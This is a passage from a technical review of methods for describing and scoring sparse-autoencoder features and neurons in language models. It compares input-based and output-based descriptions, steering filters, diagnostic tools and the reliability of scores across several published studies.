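VocabProj reads its list from the subject model's weights. An active feature adds a particular vector v to the model's activations, and for an SAE feature this vector comes from the weights that the SAE uses to rebuild those activations. The last step in a language model converts activations into logits by normalising them and multiplying by a matrix W_U. VocabProj applies that step to v alone:

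w = W_U × LayerNorm(v)

The result has one number for each token in the vocabulary. The explainer model gets the 50 tokens with the highest numbers, which the feature should promote, and the 50 with the lowest, which it should suppress.

This calculation skips all the layers between the feature and the output, which matters most for features early in the model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, discuss a layer 8 feature that activates on the word "primary". Its highest-scoring tokens are also forms of "primary". But when they steer it strongly, the model repeats the word "school", as if it were continuing a sentence after "primary". VocabProj would describe this feature's inputs well but its effect badly.

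TokenChange directly measures a feature's effect on the output. It runs the subject model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, first normally and then with the feature held at a high activation, and averages the change in each token's logit over all prompts and positions. The explainer model receives the 20 tokens that rise most and the 20 that fall most. For the "primary" feature, "school" would probably be near the top. Because TokenChange uses random text, it may miss effects that appear only where the feature normally activates.

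For all the MLP features in Gemma-2 2B, VocabProj takes about 140 times less compute than collecting top-activating text, and TokenChange about 390 times less. But both methods can only describe effects that show up as particular tokens. A feature that tracks position in a sentence, for example, has no matching tokens.

Neither method needs activating text, so both work on "dead" features, which never activate on the text researchers have sampled. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead SAE features from Gemma-2 2B and used the descriptions and token lists to write prompts that might activate them. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP layers. A single listed token after the start-of-text marker activated 73% of the revived features, while sentences written from the descriptions activated 12%. Because they tried up to 1,600 prompts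 per feature, a batch of unrelated tokens would be a useful control for chance activations.

### Which descriptions pass which test

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the methods on 12,160 features, sampled evenly across layers. These were 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, plus 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. They ran both their input-based test and their output-based test on every description. In the output-based test, a judge model picks the steered text out of three sets.

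They also combined the evidence in two ways. First, they gave the explainer model the activating text and both token lists together and had it write a single description. Second, they joined the three separate descriptions end to end. The table gives pass rates for two of the groups, with margins of error between two and three percentage points. Guessing would pass the output-based test 33.3% of the time.

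| Evidence behind the description | Llama-3.1 MLP SAEs, input | Llama-3.1 MLP SAEs, output | GPT-2 small residual SAEs, input | GPT-2 small residual SAEs, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating text | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
| All three, one new description | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 |

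Top-activating text clearly beats either token method on the input side. The token methods generally do better on the output side, but that advantage barely appears in these two groups. VocabProj was slightly behind top-activating text in both groups, and TokenChange was slightly behind it in GPT-2 small, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the results are noisy. The advantage of output evidence therefore depends on the model and the layers, and VocabProj's output-side results are generally worse in early layers.

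They also suggest that the token methods can often replace top-activating text to save compute. On the input-based test, a description written from the two token lists was only 3.5 points behind for SAE features in Gemma-2's residual stream, but 34 points behind for the Llama-3.1 MLP features.

Combining the evidence helped more consistently. A single description written from all three sources did better than one written from top-activating text alone on both tests in the table, and for Gemma-2 it beat the best single method by 6% to 10%. The main exception was Transluce's descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, which did best on the input test, probably because Transluce had already selected those descriptions by simulation score. Six graduate students who rated descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features also preferred the combined ones for both inputs and outputs.

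Evidence about a feature's output can improve a description of its inputs, but adding a description of the output can lower its input score. Joined descriptions did worse on inputs than descriptions based on top-activating text alone, by 17 points for the Llama-3.1 features, even though they included those descriptions in full. This is probably because two of the three parts concern the output, so many of the test sentences that a model writes from the joined text are about things that don't activate the feature. The same two parts would help the judge model recognise the steered text, and joined descriptions had the highest output score for the Llama-3.1 features.

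Puri and colleagues found a similar split with FADE when they compared four kinds of description for about 1,000 SAE features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b. One kind was just the ten tokens that a projection like VocabProj ranks highest, with no summary from an explainer model.

| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most promoted tokens | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
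| Their own, from top-activating text | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Neuronpedia's | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Distinctive words from activating text (TF-IDF) | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

The three kinds of description that use activating text all had the same faithfulness. The lists of promoted tokens scored 0.08 higher, equivalent to about four more matching continuations in 50. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in Gemma-2, but the size of the difference here is uncertain. The token lists also had the lowest clarity, so FADE may have skipped the faithfulness test for more of them.

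The token lists did about as well as Neuronpedia's descriptions on responsiveness and purity, which is more surprising because they were made without activating text. This may be partly because FADE rates whole sentences. If a feature activates where the next word is likely to be "hair", the word will often appear later in the sentence, and the judge model will count the sentence as a match for "hair". So a description of a feature's output can get decent input-side scores on ordinary text.

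### Input scores and intervention scores

Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several input-side scores and an intervention-based score. This seems like a strong argument for separate descriptions, because it suggests that descriptions that capture a feature's inputs better tend to capture its outputs worse.

The main text of the paper by Paulo and colleagues makes a weaker claim, reporting a "slight negative correlation" between intervention scores and one input-side score, fuzzing, for SAE features in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. The two scores also rate different descriptions of each feature. For fuzzing, the explainer model described the feature from its activating text, and for intervention scoring it described the effects of steering. The correlation therefore means that features whose inputs are harder to describe tend to have outputs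 that are slightly easier to describe. It doesn't show whether an accurate description of the inputs is any worse at predicting the effects of steering.

Paulo and colleagues suggest that some features late in a model are hard to describe by their inputs because the explainer model has to put into words whatever the earlier layers have computed, which may be complicated. Such a feature's effect can still be simple, such as making words about reputation more likely. If they are right, a feature with a low input-side score may still be interpretable, and the low score is a good reason to try describing its output.

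### How often the two sides differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sorted 100 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B by hand, half from MLP layers and half from the residual stream. For each one they compared the description written from top-activating text with the one from VocabProj:

- In 41% of cases the two were similar.
- In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together. One feature activates on "references to political events and milestones" and promotes words for days, weeks and months.
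- In another 23% the VocabProj description was a more general version of the other one.
- In the remaining 13% they had no clear relation.

They considered only descriptions that passed both of their tests. If a description has to be right about both inputs and outputs, features whose inputs and outputs differ a lot are more likely to be excluded, so the true share of similar pairs may be lower than 41%. Some pairs may also seem unrelated only because the descriptions are bad. In their example, the feature activates on "mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events", which is broad enough to describe much of any newspaper.

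Once DAFI's input and output descriptions are finished, a language model uses them and the evidence behind them to write a functional description that links the two. If the judge model rates the link as unconvincing, the agent can reword the description or gather new evidence.

Liu and colleagues ran DAFI on 250 SAE features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The input and output descriptions both passed for 215 of these, and they sorted those pairs into three relations:

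| Relation | Features | What activates the example | What steering it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: both sides express the same concept | 63 (29.3%) | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Shift: different concepts with a supported link | 137 (63.7%) | Trucks | "load", "freight", "sleeper" |
| Break: no established link | 15 (7.0%) | "progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" |

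The share of equivalent descriptions is lower than the 41% that Gur-Arieh and colleagues called similar. The two groups used different features and criteria, but DAFI's revisions may also have lowered the share. They fit each description more closely to either the feature's inputs or its outputs, which would remove any similarity that came only from vague wording.

Many of the shifts look like ordinary next-word prediction. A feature for the phrase "get it right" promotes "first" and "attempt", and one for program eligibility promotes "apply" and "file". Arad and colleagues noticed the same pattern in a feature for the word "contact", which made the model write about "lenses". DAFI's output evidence consists of changes in next-token scores, so it picks up words that tend to follow the activating text. The functional description of such a feature adds little beyond which words often follow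 that text. Other shifts are less predictable, as with the feature that activates on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel".

The 7% figure for breaks is probably too low, because a language model can find some connection between almost any two concepts, and DAFI's agent has an incentive to look for one. People's ratings of the functional descriptions mostly agreed with the judge model's, but a plausible story can persuade people too. One could check this by randomly pairing input descriptions with output descriptions from other features and counting how often the judge model still accepts a link. If it accepted 40% of these pairs, the 63.7% would mean much less.

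### Choosing features to steer

Someone choosing a feature to steer may not need a description of its output if a number can show whether steering will work. Arad and colleagues proposed such a number. They take the 20 tokens that a projection like VocabProj ranks highest for the feature, steer the feature on the prompt "In my experience,", and find which of the 20 now ranks highest among all possible next tokens. With r as its rank, p as its probability and V as the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they compute

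P = (1 − r / V) × p

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are among the same 20.

They measured both scores on 100 SAE features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third had the opposite. Few features scored high on both. The input score is based only on individual tokens, so a late feature with an input score of zero might still activate in passages about the concept it promotes.

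Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose features for AxBench, which grades steered text on whether it includes the requested concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. In layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546, a factor of 1.9. In layer 31 the average rose from 0.387 to 0.470, a factor of 1.2. Their headline claim of a two- to threefold improvement instead compares the filtered results with AxBench's original scores for SAEs, 0.191 and 0.140. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored over 1.07 in both layers.

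Liu and colleagues compared this earlier filter with DAFI's, in which a judge model picks features by reading their descriptions and scores. They used features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and both filters worked from the same steered texts. They averaged the results over every possible cut-off, from keeping a few features to keeping all of them.

DAFI's filter beat the output score by 30.5% and no filter by 23.2%, so the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. The unfiltered average was 0.140, which puts DAFI's filter at about 0.17 and the output score at about 0.13. One possible reason is that the output score measures whether steering promotes the feature's own top tokens, while AxBench grades the text against a concept assigned to the feature. DAFI found a feature that Neuronpedia describes as "Currency and exchange rates" but that promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". That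 feature could have a high output score and still be a poor choice for steering a model to write about exchange rates. A judge model that reads a description of the feature's outputs can detect the mismatch.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the output score did help on the 9B model. The two studies differ in model size, instruction tuning and how they summarise results, and a strict cut-off may work better than the average over all cut-offs. DAFI's improvement is also small in absolute terms, and on this evidence it mainly helps people avoid features whose effects don't match their labels.

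### One combined description or two

A combined description is easier to read and search, and for many features a second one would add little. Token use also matters. DAFI uses about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, compared with about 4,800 for a single TokenChange description, so covering an SAE with 16,000 features with DAFI would take around 12 billion tokens.

The main problem with a combined description is that a test may use the wrong part of it. Suppose the string-and-citrus feature is correctly described as "Activates on bowed string instruments and citrus fruit, and promotes auctions and prices". When a judge model writes sentences from this description for the clarity test, a third of them might be about auctions. Those sentences don't activate the feature, so clarity falls from 1.00 to 0.67. An evaluator would conclude that the wording is imprecise and might try to fix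 a correct description. The joined descriptions in the Llama-3.1 experiment probably lost points this way.

Separate descriptions avoid this, and they let an evaluator revise one without damaging the other. The explainer model should still see both kinds of evidence, because descriptions written from all the evidence at once did better on inputs than those written from activating text alone. In their prompt for this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues already ask for one or two sentences on what triggers the feature, what it does once triggered and how the two relate. Asking for the same content in two labelled parts would take almost no extra work, and each part could then go to its own test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues graded the whole text on both tests, so it is unclear how much splitting it would improve the scores.

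The functional description is harder to justify for every feature. It is redundant when the input and output descriptions are equivalent, and a reader could usually guess it when one tends to follow the other. It is most useful when the effect depends on the context. For example, the feature that activates on business competition promotes "war", and neither label alone would lead a reader to expect phrases like "trade war".

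## Reading the scores together to find what is wrong

One low score is rarely enough to identify a fault, because different faults can lower the same score. Purity, for example, falls both when a description is too narrow and when it is completely wrong. The other three scores usually help tell the faults apart.

### Four example features

Puri and colleagues illustrate this with four features:

| Feature | Problem | Scores |
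|---|---|---|
| 128 | It activates on the expression "under someone's belt", but the description is only "belt" | Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity |
| 1776 | It responds strongly to the word "each", but also to many unrelated general words | Lower clarity and purity |
| 7657 | It is polysemantic, and the description covers only its main concept | Low purity |
| 10647 | The description is too broad | Low responsiveness and purity |

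Features 1776 and 7657 both respond to things their descriptions leave out, but Puri and colleagues mention lower clarity only for feature 1776. This is probably because the general words that activate it appear throughout ordinary text, so many control sentences activate it about as strongly as the generated sentences do. The other concepts that activate feature 7657 are probably rarer, so text about its main concept still activates it more strongly than nearly all the control sentences do. Listing those other concepts could improve its description, but a list of everything that activates feature 1776 would be too long to be useful.

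### The string-and-citrus feature

The scores also help with the string-and-citrus feature, which makes the model write about auctions. Detection gave three descriptions of it the same score, 0.80, despite their different faults. The next table shows what FADE's scores would be for them. The clarity values are from the earlier example with ten generated sentences. Responsiveness and purity use the same 200 passages as the detection scores, assuming the 100 activating passages all activate the feature equally.

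| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Musical instruments and fruit" | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0 |
| "Violins and lemons" | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "Bowed string instruments" | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "Bowed string instruments and citrus fruit" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The description that is too broad has low clarity and high purity. The two that leave something out have perfect clarity and lower purity. All four descriptions have zero faithfulness, so even the one with perfect input-side scores is wrong about steering.

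"Violins and lemons" and "Bowed string instruments" still have identical scores. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to read the strongly activating sentences that the judge model rated as non-matching.

### From a pattern of scores to a repair

| Pattern | Likely fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The wording is too imprecise to write from, or the feature activates on only some of the text it should | Test the feature on text written from its activating examples, and make the wording more specific if that text activates it |
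| High clarity and responsiveness, low purity | The description is too narrow, covers one concept of several, or names only a weak trigger | Read the strongest non-matching sentences, then widen the wording or add what is missing |
| Low clarity and purity, higher responsiveness | The feature responds to many common, unrelated things | Avoid relying on the feature |
| All three input-side scores low | The description is wrong or much too broad | Write a new one from a fresh sample of activating text |
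| High clarity, but very few matching sentences in the dataset | The concept is missing from the dataset or very rare there | Measure responsiveness and purity on other text |
| High input-side scores, low faithfulness | The feature's effect differs from what activates it, or steering it does little | Write a separate description of the output |
| High faithfulness, low input-side scores | The description is about the output | Use it for steering, and write another for the inputs |

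The table's rows on imprecise wording, missing concepts and common unrelated triggers match the examples from Puri and colleagues. The other rows follow from how FADE computes its scores. FADE's default threshold for running the faithfulness test would hide the last pattern.

Whether a score is high or low also depends on the kind of feature. A faithfulness of 0.2 would be ordinary for an SAE feature but unusually high for a neuron.

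### What the scores showed for whole sets of descriptions

Average scores across a set of descriptions can show what usually goes wrong with them. Transluce's descriptions of Llama neurons had good clarity but often very low purity, which is typical of descriptions that cover only one of the several concepts a neuron responds to.

The descriptions that Puri and colleagues wrote for the same neurons had slightly lower clarity than Transluce's but much higher responsiveness and purity. They attribute this to Transluce's explainer model, which learned from descriptions with high simulation scores. However, the comparison favours their own method because they refined their prompts using FADE's results, and because they both wrote and tested their descriptions on text from the Pile, while Transluce used chat logs and web pages. They acknowledge that the difference in datasets may explain part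 of the gap.

Many SAE features had the same pattern of scores as the one described as "belt", including those described as "Word 'make' in different forms, expressions and concepts" and "Expressions indicating lists or explanations". These two each seem to activate on a particular token in a specific context, which the descriptions don't specify.

This pattern was stronger in larger SAEs. The next table shows how average scores changed between Gemma-2-2b SAEs with about 16,000 features and those with about 65,000. The last three rows come from *Semantic Regexes*, which tested 100 features in every layer, while Puri and colleagues used about 1,000 features from layer 20.

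| Kind of description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues' own | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Neuronpedia's | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Free text, activation value beside each token | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Free text, activating tokens marked | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Semantic regexes | −0.10 | 0 | +0.01 | −0.10 |

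With the larger SAEs, clarity fell by about 0.1 for all five kinds of description, while purity barely changed. The descriptions were therefore about as good for recognising activating text, but worse for writing it. The two studies' faithfulness results conflict. *Semantic Regexes* also reports much higher faithfulness overall, at 0.49 for its best descriptions of the smaller Gemma SAEs, compared with about 0.2 in the FADE paper, so the two papers' faithfulness scores are not comparable.

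Better explainer models raised all three input-side scores. These are the averages for SAE features in layer 20:

| Explainer model | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

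Most of the improvement came from replacing the smallest model. Giving the explainer model 50 activating sentences instead of 5 raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60 and purity from 0.67 to 0.71. Including 20 worked examples in the prompt instead of none raised responsiveness from 0.76 to 0.81 and purity from 0.70 to 0.73, but also raised the cost per 1,000 features from $2.13 to $5.09.

Neither a larger explainer model nor more activating text improved faithfulness, probably because the extra material was all about inputs. So these changes are unlikely to help if faithfulness is the only low score.

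### Comparing structured and free-text descriptions

*Semantic Regexes* uses the same four scores to evaluate descriptions written in a small formal language. The pattern `[:symbol color:]` matches the exact string "color", `[:lexeme color:]` also matches forms such as "coloring", and `[:field color:]` matches related words such as "red" and "blue". A description can combine these patterns or limit them to a context, such as politics. The best free-text descriptions in the comparison came from an explainer model that saw 20 activating examples with the activating tokens marked. GPT-4o mini was both the explainer and the judge.

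| SAE | Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 25,000 features | Free text | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| | Semantic regex | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 features | Free text | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| | Semantic regex | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 features | Free text | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
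| | Semantic regex | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

The paper concludes that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language. The clarity scores support this, but semantic regexes score 0.12 to 0.19 lower than the best free text on purity and 0.11 to 0.15 lower on faithfulness. The paper's statistical tests show that semantic regexes fall short by no more than 5% on clarity for all three SAEs, but do not show this on purity or faithfulness for any of them.

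Similar clarity with lower purity suggests that the semantic regexes are often too narrow. They are also much shorter, with a median of 41 characters versus 139 for the best free text. The language doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` also matches "Fruit", so a strict judge model could reject some activating text.

Another possible explanation is that the judge model misreads the notation, which it knows only from a short introduction. The paper reports such errors, and it includes a repeat of the input-side tests with GPT-4o as both explainer and judge, to test whether a stronger model changes the results. The gap in purity on the GPT-2 features was 0.12 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.13 with GPT-4o mini. The choice of model therefore makes little difference, but GPT-4o had the same short introduction, so it could also misread the notation. Having people rate some of the sentences against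 the regexes would be a better check.

FADE's scores also don't measure whether a description is easy for people to use. In a study with 24 AI experts, each participant read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The study measured the gap between the highest activation on the three phrases and the activation on the near miss. Participants did as well or better with semantic regexes on 9 of the 12 features.

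One feature activates on phrases like "expected to", but its free-text description also mentions anticipation and prediction. This led one participant to write a sentence about not knowing the meaning of "expected to" as a near miss, but the sentence strongly activated the feature. However, the researchers had chosen 12 features that already had accurate descriptions in both formats, so the study provides little evidence about how the formats compare on typical features.

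### Separating faults of the SAE from faults of the explainer model

Rewriting a description only helps if the description is at fault. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, present a visual tool that helps researchers decide whether a problem comes from the SAE or from the explainer model. Researchers use it to sort features into five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Source of the fault | Suggested repair |
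|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | The descriptions capture what the activating examples share | None | Keep the feature |
| Missed Syntax | They leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | Explainer model | Write new descriptions with a more targeted prompt |
| Missed Context | They leave out a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer model | Write new descriptions with a more targeted prompt |
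| Noisy Activation | The activating examples have no coherent pattern | SAE | Discard the feature or retrain the SAE |
| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | SAE | Retrain the SAE |

The first stage compares pairs of features with similar directions in the SAE to look for Incoherent Splitting. In one pair, one feature activates on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". The first feature covers words that begin with "sta" but excludes "state" for no apparent reason. Each feature's description looked accurate on its own, so testing one feature at a time would probably have missed this.

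In the second stage, the researcher decides whether the remaining features have adequate descriptions. For each feature, the tool shows 20 activating examples, drawn equally from four bands of activation strength, and one description from each of three explainer models. Each description has a fuzzing score, a detection score and an embedding score. The embedding score measures whether a text-similarity model places the description closer to activating text than to other text.

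The tool also measures how far the three explainer models agree. It splits the descriptions into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. The consensus score is then

consensus = (1/3) × Σ [(E − 1) / 2 × W]

where the sum runs over the groups, E is the number of explainer models with a phrase in the group, and W is the total weight of its phrases. Each explainer model has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases.

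Suppose two explainer models describe the string-and-citrus feature as "bowed string instruments", and the third adds "citrus fruit". The string-instrument group has E = 3 and W = 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so it contributes 2.5. The citrus group has only one explainer model, so it contributes nothing. The consensus score is 2.5 / 3 = 0.83, which is high even though two of the three descriptions miss half of what activates the feature. If all three had missed the citrus fruit, the score would be 1. Kim and colleagues recognise that explainer models may share biases, so they also show the scores and have researchers read the examples.

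In the third stage, the researcher checks the activating examples for patterns that all the descriptions miss. Finding a missed surface pattern or context suggests that the problem is in the explainer models, while finding no pattern in the examples suggests that it is in the SAE.

Kim and colleagues tested the tool on all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b. Three researchers experienced in interpretability each spent about two hours assigning 138 to 168 labels by hand, first to pairs of features and then to single features. A classifier trained on these labels sorted the remaining features.

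| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy Activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed Syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed Context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent Splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three experts attributed over 80% of the failures to Noisy Activation, which suggests better prompts for the explainer models would do little for this SAE. They disagreed far more about which descriptions had missed syntax and which had missed context.

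These counts depend mostly on the classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the DECODE researchers independently labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand into a final category, and the researcher then decided the reference labels. Kim and colleagues scored the experts' labels and the classifier's labels against these reference labels using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories so that rare ones count equally. The experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The comparison may underrate the classifier, because the tool deliberately shows experts ambiguous features.

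Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with fixed score thresholds, which reached a macro-F1 of 0.36, not far below the 0.37 to 0.41 of the three experts' full results. But the thresholds identified only 10% of the noisy features and put 58% of them in the Well-Explained category, whereas the experts identified 67% to 87%. Combining the three experts' labels raised macro-F1 to 0.62, mainly because more features in the comparison set then had a human label.

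The biggest weakness of DECODE's diagnosis is that it doesn't test a feature's effect on the model's output. It could easily assign Noisy Activation to a feature with complicated inputs but a simple effect, like the reputation feature that Paulo and colleagues found, and suggest discarding it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features and features best described by their output may need their own category. Intervention scoring or faithfulness would be a sensible check on noisy features before discarding them or retraining the SAE.

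### Averages, harmonic means and pass marks

Many people will still want one number to rank descriptions or decide which ones to keep. The simplest is the average, but it hides low scores. A description that scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average, 0.70, as one that scores 0.7 on all four dimensions.

The harmonic mean penalises low scores more. For n scores, it is

harmonic mean = n / (1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + … + 1/s_n)

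The uneven description gets 4 / (3/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.30, and the even one gets 0.70. The harmonic mean shows that something is wrong, but not which score is low. The uneven description could be excellent for finding text and useless for steering, or the reverse.

The harmonic mean is also a bad choice when one of the scores is always close to zero. For neurons, FADE's faithfulness is so low that chance could explain it. The next table combines the published averages for four layers of Gemma-2-2b:

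| Layer | Average of the input-side scores | Faithfulness | Average of all four | Harmonic mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.009 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.011 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The harmonic mean ranks the layers in the same order as faithfulness, so the ranking may be mostly noise. It puts layer 12 above layer 20, even though layer 12 has by far the worst input-side scores.

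The choice of formula can also change which method looks best. On SAE features, the descriptions by Puri and colleagues average 0.56 across the four properties, compared with 0.48 for plain lists of promoted tokens. The harmonic mean is 0.43 for both, because the lists have higher faithfulness.

A harmonic mean is more useful when each score detects errors that the other misses, as Oikarinen and colleagues found when they combined pairs of measures. Of FADE's input-side scores, clarity and purity make the best pair, because clarity drops when a description is too broad and purity drops when it is too narrow. In the string-and-citrus example, the harmonic mean of clarity and purity is 0.56 for "Musical instruments and fruit", 0.75 for "Violins and lemons" and 1 for the full description. Faithfulness measures something different, so it is better to report it separately.

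DAFI's published input score for a set of features can be higher than the scores of the individual descriptions, because Liu and colleagues average activation coverage and boundary rejection separately and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Suppose one description has a coverage of 1.0 and a rejection of 0.2, and another has the reverse. Each has a harmonic mean of 0.33, but both rates average 0.6 across the two descriptions, so the reported score would be 0.6.

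Separate pass marks avoid this problem. DAFI's joint criterion requires coverage and rejection of at least 0.8, an output score of at least 0.5 and a functional score of at least 4 out of 5, all for the same set of three descriptions. In the main experiment, the first descriptions had an average coverage of 0.87 and an average rejection of 0.80, but only 20 of 250 features met the criterion. After revision, 200 did. Of the 50 that still failed, 35 had an inadequate description of the input or the output. The other 15 failed only on the functional score, and are probably the 15 features for which Liu and colleagues found no established link between input and output.

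Pass marks show what failed, but chance can put a description on either side of the cut-off. Suppose an evaluator tests a description on ten activating prompts and ten near misses, and the feature behaves as predicted on 90% of such prompts. The description still has about a 14% chance of missing the 0.8 pass mark on at least one set. Adding criteria makes such failures more common. The scores are therefore worth publishing alongside the pass rate.

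### Repairing only the part that failed

DAFI also uses its pass marks to decide what to revise. Liu and colleagues give the agent a table of likely causes and repairs:

| Failure | Likely cause | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Low activation coverage | The test prompts don't contain the real trigger | Narrow the description to the observed token pattern and write new prompts |
| Low boundary rejection | The description also covers nearby text that it shouldn't | Add explicit exclusions and harder near misses |
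| Low output score | The description misses promoted tokens or includes suppressed ones | Look at more tokens, change the steering prompts or revise the description |
| Low functional score | The link is wrong or lacks evidence | Rewrite the link, or steer in a different context, position or strength first |
| One score rises and another falls | The repair had a side effect | Return to the best earlier version and try another kind of repair, or stop |

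The agent makes the smallest change that the evidence supports and reruns only the steps that depend on it. For example, a new output description doesn't require new activating examples. This saves tokens and prevents random changes to the parts that already work. Finally, the agent keeps the best complete set of three descriptions rather than combining the best parts of different rounds, because a functional description written for one pair of input and output descriptions may not fit another.

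The agent went through 2.9 rounds per feature on average, and only 8 of the 250 features reached the ten-round limit. The output score still ended lower than it began for 5.2% of features, and the functional score did for 6.4%.

The loop also gives weak descriptions several chances to pass. If a feature behaves as predicted on only 70% of prompts, its description has about a 15% chance of scoring at least 0.8 on both tests with ten prompts of each kind. Over three rounds with new prompts, that rises to about 38%, even if the revisions don't improve the description. Testing the final descriptions once more on new prompts would show how many passed by luck.

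Both of the suggested input-side repairs make descriptions narrower, but sometimes a description needs to be wider. For example, "Violins and lemons" should be widened to bowed string instruments and citrus fruit, and adding "but not violas" would make it less accurate. The agent can choose a different repair after reading the evidence, but neither input-side score requires it to look for activating text that the description leaves out. Measuring purity after each repair would check for such omissions.

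## Checking that the scores can be trusted

A low score is a reason to rewrite a description only if a second test of the same feature would give a similar score. The score must also reflect the description, not the judge model's mistakes. Even a repeatable and accurate score covers only one feature, so it can't show whether the description fits other features just as well.

### Repeating the same test

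To find out how repeatable the scores are, van der Ben and colleagues scored the same SAE features several times, changing one part of the procedure each time. They tested simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity metric on the small model Pythia-160M and the multilingual model Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 active features per experiment and always used Gemini Flash as the judge model.

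| What changed | Versions compared |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia and GitHub code |
| Random draw | Five random sets of 10 passages from a feature's 100 strongest |
| Explainer model | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini |
| Wording | The original description and three paraphrases of it |
| SAE architecture | Three SAE designs (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard ReLU) |

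They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

intraclass correlation = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes from run to run. Suppose features' typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each feature's score also has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. The intraclass correlation is then 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5, so half of the variation in a single run is noise. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.2, the correlation would be 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. Van der Ben and colleagues count values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when scores for the same feature differ more than scores for different features.

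Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

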